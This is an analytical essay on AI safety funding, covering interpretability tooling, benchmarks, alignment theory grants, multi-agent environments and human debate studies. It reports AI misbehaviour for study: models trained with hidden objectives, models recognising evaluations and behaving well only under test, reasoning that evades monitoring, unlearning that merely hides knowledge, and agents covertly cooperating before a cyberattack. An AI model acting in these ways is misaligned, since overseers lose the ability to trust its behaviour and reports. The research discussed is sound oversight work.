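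Funders can see a launch more easily than the work that prepares for it. When Lin made Neuronpedia's code public in March 2025, he could announce 4 terabytes of data, 11 models and more than 50 million explanations. Before that, he had paused most new features for two months to tidy and document the code. At a six-monthly check-in during those two months, he would have had little to report, although the work allowed other people to run the site themselves and add to it.

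A grant for TransformerLens 3.0 was mainly meant to make the library cheaper to maintain, though it too looked like a grant for a new product. Supporting a new type of model now means writing one adapter instead of rebuilding the model. Larson is also building a tool that has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft the adapter. If that works well, a small grant could pay for maintenance for longer. But the new version no longer adjusts a model's internal numbers when it loads them, so users whose old experiments depend on those adjustments have to switch them back on. Larson also warns that the layer that keeps old code running takes effort to maintain and might not be included in version 4.

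This kind of work lost one of its funders when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund at the same time, with about $1 million to start. The new fund aims to support early-stage projects and is open to individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with a new idea. A maintainer can apply as an individual, but fixing bugs in a library from 2022 isn't an early-stage project or a new idea.

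Funders could decide better if they knew which tools researchers lacked, but they have very little systematic evidence about this. In 2026 a developer of TransformerLens 3.0 asked AI safety researchers in a survey which free tools they wished existed. He expected many to ask for additions to existing tools, which would be a reason to pay for maintenance. The survey closed on 1 September with a promise to publish the answers by field and seniority, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. An earlier survey, in 2022, received only 22 responses and concentrated on tools powered by language models.

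### What feature dictionaries did for safety

Feature dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was the wrong unit to study, since many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate the overlapping patterns.

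To build the weighted sum of directions described earlier, it first calculates each direction's strength from the model's list of numbers, x:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The strength fᵢ stays at zero unless x matches the pattern wᵢ closely enough to overcome the threshold set by cᵢ. The resulting weighted sum, x̂, approximates x. In a basic version, training adjusts the patterns, thresholds and directions to make this quantity as small as possible:

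loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part measures the error in the approximation. The second part grows as more directions become active, and λ sets its weight. Suppose one dictionary has an error of 1.0 and strengths that add up to 10, while another has an error of 0.6 and strengths that add up to 16. The first has the lower loss when λ is 0.1 (2.0 against 2.2), but the second does when λ is 0.05 (1.4 against 1.5). The researcher chooses λ, so the dictionary's contents depend partly on that choice. The formula has no term that rewards a direction for matching a concept the model uses.

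This makes it hard to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores often didn't distinguish the resulting dictionaries from those of trained models. Some features of trained models clearly reflect something learned, but the scores often can't show whether a particular dictionary contains them.

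In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionaries could help detect harmful intent in users' messages (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). They compared detectors built from dictionary features with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in x by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe needs labelled examples but no dictionary. It was nearly perfect, even on kinds of message absent from its training data. The dictionary-based detectors did worse on these unfamiliar messages. A probe trained on the autoencoder's approximation x̂ also did worse on them, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. The dictionary did help the team notice misleading patterns in its data, but the team still decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

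A probe can only look for something the researcher has already thought of, so dictionaries should be more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. The successful teams also had access to the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the dictionaries contributed.

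By then many researchers were changing direction. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an approach that applies light tools such as probes to specific safety problems instead of trying to explain a whole model, and estimates that 30 to 60 people worked on it full time. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has also shifted over the past year, from fully decomposing models towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the company needs to investigate real incidents in which its models behaved badly. This move towards shorter-term, more measurable work happened inside companies, without a grantmaker asking for it.

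### The return to single neurons

Late in 2026, researchers began to question whether interpretability had needed feature dictionaries at all. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. He helped produce some of that evidence and now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

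Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated jobs are connected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it a random mixture. But the example also shows how much the 90% figure depends on what a researcher counts as one job. Cammarata calls the number rough and the essay a working hypothesis.

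Goodfire followed it with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe models are easy to understand.

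Anthropic's fellowship programme supplied evidence from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it respond. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron can do different jobs at different times. In one model, for example, the same neuron adds "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel.

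The practical tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* suggest that neurons are useful but limited. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons are also already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary to use them.

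The sceptics have some good arguments. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many. The number matters more than the share to a person trying to follow the model's reasoning. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the debate, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. The summary also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

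Dictionaries have another problem, whichever side is right about neurons. Researchers read a larger f as more of the same concept. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions where each direction produced one task alone, but the two together produced an unrelated third. He trained these directions to behave strangely, so ordinary dictionary entries may not do the same, but researchers can't assume they don't.

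If the field returns to neurons, much of the money spent on feature dictionaries will have bought tools of limited use. Companies provided a good deal of that money, including the funding for Gemma Scope. The platforms that philanthropists helped fund should keep more of their usefulness. Neuronpedia began with neurons, switched to dictionaries and now also hosts newer methods. TransformerLens gives researchers access to a model's internal numbers, whatever theory they use to interpret them. Both platforms could adapt because people kept maintaining them.

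### What benchmarks measured

Benchmarks have had different problems. One is that models outgrow them. CVE-Bench separated strong models from weak ones for less than a year before the best score reached 90%. At that level a model has only four of the 40 tasks left to solve. With so few tasks, the standard error of the score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) = 4.7 percentage points

so a rival that scores 95% may be no better. The benchmark still did part of its job. It gave early warning that models were getting much better at breaking into websites, and a saturated test can still show that a model is dangerous. A funder who wants to keep tracking progress, however, has to pay for a harder version, and will soon have to pay again.

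Some safety benchmarks may barely measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined results from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a general capability score for each model, and found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked that score. If a truthfulness benchmark rises whenever models get better at everything, a company can report safety progress without having done any safety work. A grant for such a benchmark pays for a measure on which the company's models would have improved anyway. This is much less of a problem for CVE-Bench, which is explicitly designed to measure a dangerous capability.

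By contrast, a more knowledgeable model usually looks less safe on WMDP, because it has more hazardous knowledge too. Unlearning aims to break that link by lowering the WMDP score while leaving the model's other abilities intact. Several methods do lower the score, but when Shone and Dunlap used the cybersecurity questions to study models that other researchers had treated with these methods, most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. The more general methods seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when something in the input triggers it. Guessing would score 25% on questions with four possible answers. A model that scores 25% may have lost the facts, or it may only have stopped giving them, in which case someone might be able to recover them.

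WMDP delivered what the grant paid for, and many researchers used it, but a good score on it can give false reassurance. Researchers found this problem by looking inside the models. A funder of another such benchmark could also set aside money to check what a passing score means.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 transcripts to measure how well models could tell tests from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models studied are now well out of date. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, which matters much more when testing its intentions than when testing its knowledge.

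Researchers have often looked for this suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but that method is getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. A newer model could suspect a test and write nothing about it, so Anthropic's team is working on ways to detect misaligned thinking from a model's internal activity. The value of some benchmarks may therefore come to depend on progress in interpretability.

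## Whether funders can back theory that promises no product

Neuronpedia and WMDP both gave their funders a product they could examine. Agent foundations and the mathematical theory of alignment are the hardest test of whether funders will pay for work that promises no product, because a theorist may spend three years on a definition and then discard it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a single $160 million grant for alignment theory, though little of it may reach agent foundations.

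### What theorists need

Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes a typical problem in agent foundations. An AI system that can rewrite itself might lose the properties that make it safe. Demski wants to find conditions under which it would choose to keep them, and conditions under which people could justifiably trust it. Trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself is difficult because you can't predict in detail what it will do, so you have to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals. A solution would be a list of conditions and a proof that they are enough. A grant proposal can't list those conditions in advance, because finding them is the research, so Demski mainly needs a salary.

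Theorists also need things that a funder can easily specify, such as somewhere to meet. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, organised its third theory conference in 2026, a five-day event for more than 100 people who could propose and lead their own sessions. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) also offered a three-month fellowship with $6,000 a month for travel and housing, or $18,000 per fellow. Iliad selects people by their estimated mathematical strength, which is much easier to judge than whether an idea about agency will produce useful results.

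Good places to publish are scarce too. The organisers of a planned Alignment journal complain that machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and that forum posts rarely get deep expert review unless they become very popular. They intend to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. Under one possible pay scale, an excellent, early review of a 20-page paper would earn $1,500, including a bonus for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. They also aim to help funders recognise the best alignment research. A programme officer who can't follow a proof could read an expert's summary of the paper, but only after the theorist has finished writing it.

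Software can check some proofs without a referee. In Lean, a mathematician writes each step in a formal language and the program confirms that it follows from what came before. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025), then the institute's chief scientist, asked Lean's users for experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification. But Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, so a valid proof will pass even if the theorem defines "trust" badly.

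Funders can even specify some of the research questions. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for the government's Alignment Project, lists dozens. One is whether AIs trained to debate each other have a critical learning rate, or size of training step, that guarantees that training ends with honesty as a debater's best strategy. Another, which builds on work by the theorist Vanessa Kosoy, is how to favour simple hypotheses in a way that real computers could use, so that proofs about alignment would apply to real systems as well as idealised ones. A mathematician could check an answer to either question. But there may be no answer, and somebody had to invent the definitions before anyone could ask. Demski thinks confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, is still what holds AI safety back. A call for proposals to resolve that kind of confusion is much harder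 to write than one for work on a precise mathematical question.

### Why agent foundations shrank

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it turned to a more engineering-heavy programme. By December 2020, its leaders judged that this programme had largely failed. MIRI kept a small agent foundations team but did not try to expand it. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research and set out to win an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The agent foundations team left at the end of that June.

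Outside funders did not force this decision. MIRI had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, because large donations in 2020 and 2021 had covered its needs. It was spending $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year. Its leaders understood the research as well as anyone and had the money to continue. MIRI explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time.

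Short timelines can make theory a worse investment even for a funder with no preference for checkable work. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how soon they expected artificial general intelligence, and the median answer was nine years. If it has an even chance of arriving within nine years, and a theory would take that long to finish, the theory has an even chance of being ready in time. That would halve the value of the theory project in the earlier comparison from 5 units of progress to 2.5, which is less than the benchmark's 4.

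That reasoning fits awkwardly with MIRI's new aim. A reader of MIRI's announcement pointed out that a pause helps by giving people extra time to do something in particular, and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host research on the problems it thinks people must solve. MIRI had considered turning the team into an independent group under its legal umbrella, with separate funding, but decided against it.

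People disagree about how much the team achieved. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team's work a clear success and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Critics of agent foundations argue that its idealised models have produced few testable predictions about real AI systems. Both views may be right, since a theory can change how people think about agents without making any particular AI system safer.

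Deep learning damaged the field in two ways. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed MIRI's staff more than some had expected, which made slow research look less likely to finish in time. The leading AI systems also turned out to be huge trained neural networks, while much of the field's theory described perfect reasoners that no computer could run.

A commenter on MIRI's strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them with the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, and argued that conceptual progress is often invisible until it arrives suddenly. If so, regular milestones are a poor way to judge a theorist, but a funder who drops them still can't tell slow progress from no progress.

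There is little direct evidence against funders here. Demski wrote his appeal a little over a month after losing his job, when he had no grant, and invited monthly donations from individuals because he preferred not to justify his work regularly in applications. A month is too short to prove anything, since a single investigation at Coefficient Giving often takes longer. However, he spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on discussions about the team's future and then on applying for grants and jobs.

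MIRI's retreat from agent foundations may also have put other funders off. If a foundation stopped considering the field because the field's pioneers had lost hope, it would be deferring to experts, but outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a foundation that dislikes work it can't check. The best-supported explanation for MIRI's own decision is the fear of running out of time. Funders' preferences could at most explain why others didn't quickly take over the work.

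### From $143,000 to $160 million

Timaeus, another group of alignment theorists, did far better. It began as a plan for six months of research on how structure develops inside a neural network during training. Its work builds on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. For an idealised learner that has seen n examples, the theory gives each possible solution an approximate cost:

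cost ≈ n × L + λ × log n

The learner favours the solution with the lowest score, nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples and L is the solution's average error per example. The learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity and is higher when the parameters have to be set more precisely to keep the error low. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.12 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 40. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 189 and the complex one 376. With 100,000 examples, they score about 12,115 and 10,461, so the learner favours the complex one. It should switch at around 14,400 examples.

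Researchers hope to predict similar changes in real models, including a change towards deception, early enough to intervene. Real networks don't learn exactly as the theory assumes, so this may not work. But researchers can estimate λ in a real network, so Timaeus has something to measure, unlike people working on Demski's problem.

According to Manifund (2026), Timaeus received its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023 from four Manifund regrantors: Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, said the money let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later that year. Both sources gave again in 2024, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025.

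In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was joining researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, working on several kinds of theory together with experiments. It is looking for principled reasons to believe that a system that behaves well in testing will keep doing so where nobody can easily control it, but warns that all of its bets could fail.

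Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, according to Resolution. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million, almost a third of the total, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. A programme officer can count researchers and read a computing bill without understanding the mathematics, but these conditions concern the research's inputs rather than its results. Resolution mentions no requirement to prove anything, and regards evidence that alignment is hard as a worthwhile result.

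The base also includes a regranting budget, which Resolution calls small without giving the amount. Some of it will go to alignment research elsewhere and some to shared infrastructure that Resolution depends on. The people choosing which tools to support will therefore be users of those tools, as Neel Nanda was when he paid for work on TransformerLens.

The whole grant is slightly larger than Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on technical safety research, although it will presumably last several years. The grant refutes the claim that big funders won't pay for theory unless somebody promises a product. Critics can still argue that funders need some other reassurance before they give theory serious money, and Resolution could offer two kinds.

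### What reputation and automation changed

The founders' careers were the more obvious reassurance, because a grantmaker can assess them even if it can't assess singular learning theory. Coefficient Giving presented the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving. He had helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models, and came from the team that ran the Alignment Project.

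A fair funder would also pay attention to it. In the earlier example, one review of a theory proposal had a reliability of 0.2. With k independent pieces of evidence, each as noisy as that review, the reliability rises to

k / (k + 4)

Four pieces of evidence bring it to 0.5, and sixteen bring it to 0.8, the figure for benchmarks. The chance of funding for a theory project with a true value of 2 then rises from 7% after one piece to 50% after four and 93% after sixteen. The growing grants to Timaeus fit this pattern, but they would also fit a funder who merely became more comfortable with people it had met before. The amounts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

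The other reassurance was automation. Resolution argues that AI models can now run experiments and make real progress in mathematics. It cites AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution also argues that theory suits automation because proofs filter out false progress better than experiments do. A funder can thus expect a theory group to produce more results when given more computing power, which was hardly true when theorists worked with pen and paper.

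Automation helps much less with choosing what to prove. Resolution admits that finding good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that current models lack the judgement of the best researchers, and that its own proofs will concern simplified cases. If funders come to prefer theory that ends in a machine-checkable proof, the bias towards checkable work could reappear within theory, and people still looking for the right definition would lose out.

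Agent foundations may gain little from the grant. Resolution lists it as an area of interest but will start with only some of the areas on its list, and the final choice depends on which research directors join. At its launch, Resolution said that no large alignment organisation focused on theory. So critics were right that no funder had backed theory on a large scale before 2026, although perhaps nobody with Irving's record had asked for the money.

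### Grants that specify no product

Theorists without such a record need funders who will pay before the evidence exists. Several kinds of grant make this possible.

| Type of grant | Usual size | What a theorist needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting at Manifund | Budgets of $50,000 to $200,000 per regrantor in its larger plan for 2026 | One regrantor who believes in the idea |
| Transformative AI Fund | Below $150,000 | An early-stage project |
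| General support | Any | A donor who trusts the organisation |
| S-process | Varies widely | At least one enthusiastic evaluator |
| Project Tailwind | $200,000 to more than $200 million | A founder with a convincing record and plan |

Regranting depends on one person's knowledge. In October 2023 Joel Becker spent $7,200 of his Manifund budget on five weeks of the philosopher Rob Long's time, so that Long could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and has tested one of Anthropic's models for signs relevant to its welfare. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of a few opportunities the professional has missed. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025.

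Manifund also calculates that its grant to Timaeus was worth more than everything its regrantors have spent. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. That would make the original $143,000 worth $7.6 million now, against total regranting of $5.2 million. The result depends heavily on the 20%, which Manifund calls conservative. At 10% the grant would be worth $3.8 million, and it would cover total regranting only if Timaeus deserved at least 14% of the credit. The calculation also measures how much money a later funder gave, which could be a poor guide to how much the work improves safety.

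Small funders have a reason to hold back from such bets. Manifund describes "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay so that it can save its own money. One reader suggested that if a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the second grant should go back to the small funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar. It gives some people budgets for quick early grants and tops up those budgets when their choices match those made in the main round. Both schemes reward speed, but they also reward guessing what the larger funder will like, so if that funder undervalues theory, the early funders will learn to undervalue it too.

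General support avoids this by leaving the choice of work to the grantee. The MIRI employee who praised the agent foundations team said that MIRI wants to be free to try strange things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who want to buy a known product should send it less money. A reader asked which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell and what they had cost. The employee named two successes and a failure, but said that past work would not help outsiders much to judge what MIRI would try next. This freedom doesn't guarantee funding for theory, since MIRI used it to stop funding its theorists.

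The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, which gives a single enthusiast more weight than averaging scores would. A computer program has the evaluators take turns assigning small sums to whichever applicant they value most at that point, taking into account what the others have already given. Suppose one evaluator scores a theory project 9 and a benchmark 5, while two others score the theory project 1 and the benchmark 5. Averaging the scores would rank the benchmark first, by 5 to 3.7. In the S-process, the first evaluator would start by funding the theory project. Theorists still need one evaluator who can recognise good theory, and the donor chooses the evaluators. Manifund reports that Lightcone Commons uses the same process but aims to run four rounds a year and take less of everyone's time.

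Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* announces a public call for founders of new organisations. Applicants submit their record, abilities and vision, and promising ones have a short meeting with the staff. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns founders that the outcome they want, avoiding a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure. The funder publishes a list of ideas but invites founders to pitch better ones. The smallest grants, of $200,000 to $2 million, pay for 9 to 18 months of research or planning, and a founder whose idea is going well can apply for more after three months.

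A large funder is unlikely to go much further than this from buying a specified product, but the approach suits some theorists much better than others. Tailwind wants ambitious people who move quickly and can build a team. Irving and Murfet would fit, but a mathematician who wants to spend three years thinking about trust might not.

The $143,000 grant that started Timaeus would also fall below Tailwind's minimum. EA Funds intends its Transformative AI Fund for grants of that size, and the fund's starting money would cover about seven of them. The fund accepts applications at any time and expects many of its best grants to be for things it would never have thought to request.

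## What multi-agent research, human oversight studies and governance would need built

Critics say three kinds of work besides theory are underfunded: multi-agent environments, human studies of scalable oversight, and governance tooling. All three need infrastructure to be built. A contractor could start on some of it next week, but other parts have no agreed specification.

### A society without a score

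CVE-Bench can mark an AI agent's attempt automatically because the attack either damaged the website or didn't. A simulated society has no such test. Suppose two AI agents sell identical goods to ten other agents. Each item costs 4 to supply and is worth 10 to a buyer, and each buyer wants one. If the sellers compete and the price settles at 5, each buyer gains 5 and each seller, with five customers, also gains 5. If the sellers collude and charge 8, each buyer gains 2 and each seller gains 20.

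The total gain is 60 in both cases, so a score that adds up everyone's gains can't detect the cartel. A score for how well the sellers cooperate would go up. A score based on the worst-off agent falls from 5 to 2, as most people would want, but it would also penalise a very useful trade that left one agent slightly worse off. Somebody has to decide whose interests count, and how to weigh them, before anyone can write the grading code.

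Existing platforms handle this in different ways. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, puts game-playing agents into small shared worlds where, for example, they can harvest a resource until it runs out. It scores the agents under test by their average reward when they meet unfamiliar players. This works because the designers wrote the rewards into the game, which nobody has done for a real market. In Concordia, a later DeepMind library, language-model agents write out what they are trying to do, and another model, acting as game master, decides what happens. A result may depend on the game master's assumptions as much as on the agents. In *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation of a small town with 25 characters, people rated how believable the characters were, which is a sensible test for a game but a poor guide to safety.

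Even with a good score, the results may not carry over to real deployments. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for a 2026 funding call, asks for environments in which realistic numbers of frontier-model agents interact over long periods, with tools, memory and economic constraints. It is hard to make an environment both large and realistic, and one suggested compromise is to replace the frontier models with smaller ones trained to imitate them. If an imitation makes the same choice as the original 98% of the time, it matches the original on 50 choices in a row only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and in a negotiation one different choice can change everything after it.

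Realism is also expensive. If 1,000 agents each take 200 actions at a cent per action, one run costs $2,000. Because the agents influence one another, each run gives only one observation of whether the market crashed. Thirty runs under each of five sets of rules would cost $300,000. Imitation models at a tenth of the price would cut that to $30,000, but the researcher would then have to show that they behave like the originals.

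Schmidt Sciences also wants researchers to establish when people should trust a simulation's conclusions. A programme officer can check that an environment runs, handles many agents and gives repeatable results. Checking whether its conclusions hold outside the simulation requires records of what real agents did, and companies have most of those. Some incidents do become public. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI communicated and collaborated before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers could use a detailed record of such an incident to test whether a simulation ever produces anything like it.

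### The 2026 multi-agent call

Schmidt Sciences announced its call in June 2026 together with Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total funding at up to $10 million. It argues that most safety evaluations test models in isolation, although new collective behaviour can emerge suddenly when many agents interact.

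The $10 million is for test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems for agents, and methods of oversight. Schmidt Sciences stresses the environments because researchers in the other areas need them to compare their methods. Grants last one or two years and come in two tiers, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The budget would cover 33 grants at the lower maximum or ten at the higher. Open Philanthropy gave away $25 million, two and a half times as much, through its 2023 call for agent benchmarks.

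The selection criteria give the critics some support. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers consider whether a proposal's milestones and deliverables are well defined and achievable in the time available. Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects in one-year instalments, and later ones depend partly on progress towards the proposal's goals. Conceptual work is out of scope unless it has a technical element or a plausible route to one. A team that spent its first year discovering that its definition of collusion was poor might struggle to get the second instalment.

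But a funder who mainly wanted results that are easy to check would have written a different call. Simple repeated games are among the easiest multi-agent experiments to run and score, and this call excludes them unless applicants can show how the results would extend to realistic agents. It also invites formal definitions of collective agency, which arises when a group of agents behaves like a single agent with its own goals. Schmidt Sciences criticises several existing definitions because they require an infeasible number of observations or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply. Work on better definitions would be close to agent foundations, except that the definitions must be usable in realistic settings.

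Other funding calls overlap with this one. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 programme on trustworthy AI has a branch that covers both multi-agent risks and the oversight of superhuman systems. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* lists an upper tier of $1 million to $5 million or more, enough for a large environment and several years of upkeep. The AI Safety Fund at the Frontier Model Forum had already funded two projects on groups of agents. The joint call's winners were due in autumn 2026 but do not seem to have been announced, so it is too early to tell whether the money went to environments or to work that is easier to finish in two years.

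Timing probably explains some of the earlier neglect. According to Schmidt Sciences, most current cases involve teams of agents under one person or company, and agents belonging to different parties are only beginning to interact. The OpenAI agents also all belonged to one company, and the call excludes solutions that rely on one party controlling every agent. Funders may have been slow because there was little to study. If so, funding should grow as more agents interact in real markets, even without a settled way to score the outcome.

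### A debate experiment, step by step

Human oversight studies have a clearer measure of success, which is whether people reach the right answer. Several test debate between AI systems, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Early tests had mixed results. According to The Alignment Project's list of studies it wanted to fund, OpenAI's human studies around 2020 found that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

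*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed judgements from 507 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person first chose between two opposing general statements about a technology, such as that reliable supersonic aircraft have or have not been built. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for exploratory research but lost interest when supersonic travel proved unworkable.

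In the debate condition, participants then read a three-round exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the specific statements in turns of at most 100 words. They answered an attention-check question and chose again. In one version of the experiment, the final choice was about a different fact within the same topic, to test whether what they had learned carried over.

In the control condition, called consultancy, a single copy of the model argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, and the judge could question it. This resembles ordinary training from human feedback, where nobody argues against the system that a person is judging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made worse judgements.

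Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, 38 (41%) were right before and 53 (58%) were right after. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the reverse. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. When the final question was about a different fact, 58% of judges got it right, but the sample was too small to rule out luck.

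This is encouraging but not strong evidence for debate. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. They finished about 9 percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and had no specialists check them. The questions were also simple matters of fact, whereas people will most need help when they supervise long and complicated work.

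### What a human judgement costs

The experiment needed about 690 recruits to produce its 507 usable responses. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across the conditions and was £16.93 for the main debate condition. If a session took 20 minutes, each recruit would have been paid about £5.64 at that rate. Including pay for unusable responses, each usable response would have cost about £7.70 before Prolific's fees.

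*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for a better estimate. Participants were offered $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, and 369 of the 400 responses were usable. If everyone was paid, each usable judgement cost between $4.88 and $5.42 before fees. Longer tasks cost more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, budgeted $3,000 for 200 people, including fees and bonuses, or $15 each for a task that typically took 48 minutes. For hour-long group discussions, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) estimates $11,000 to $15,000 for 750 people, or roughly $15 to $20 each.

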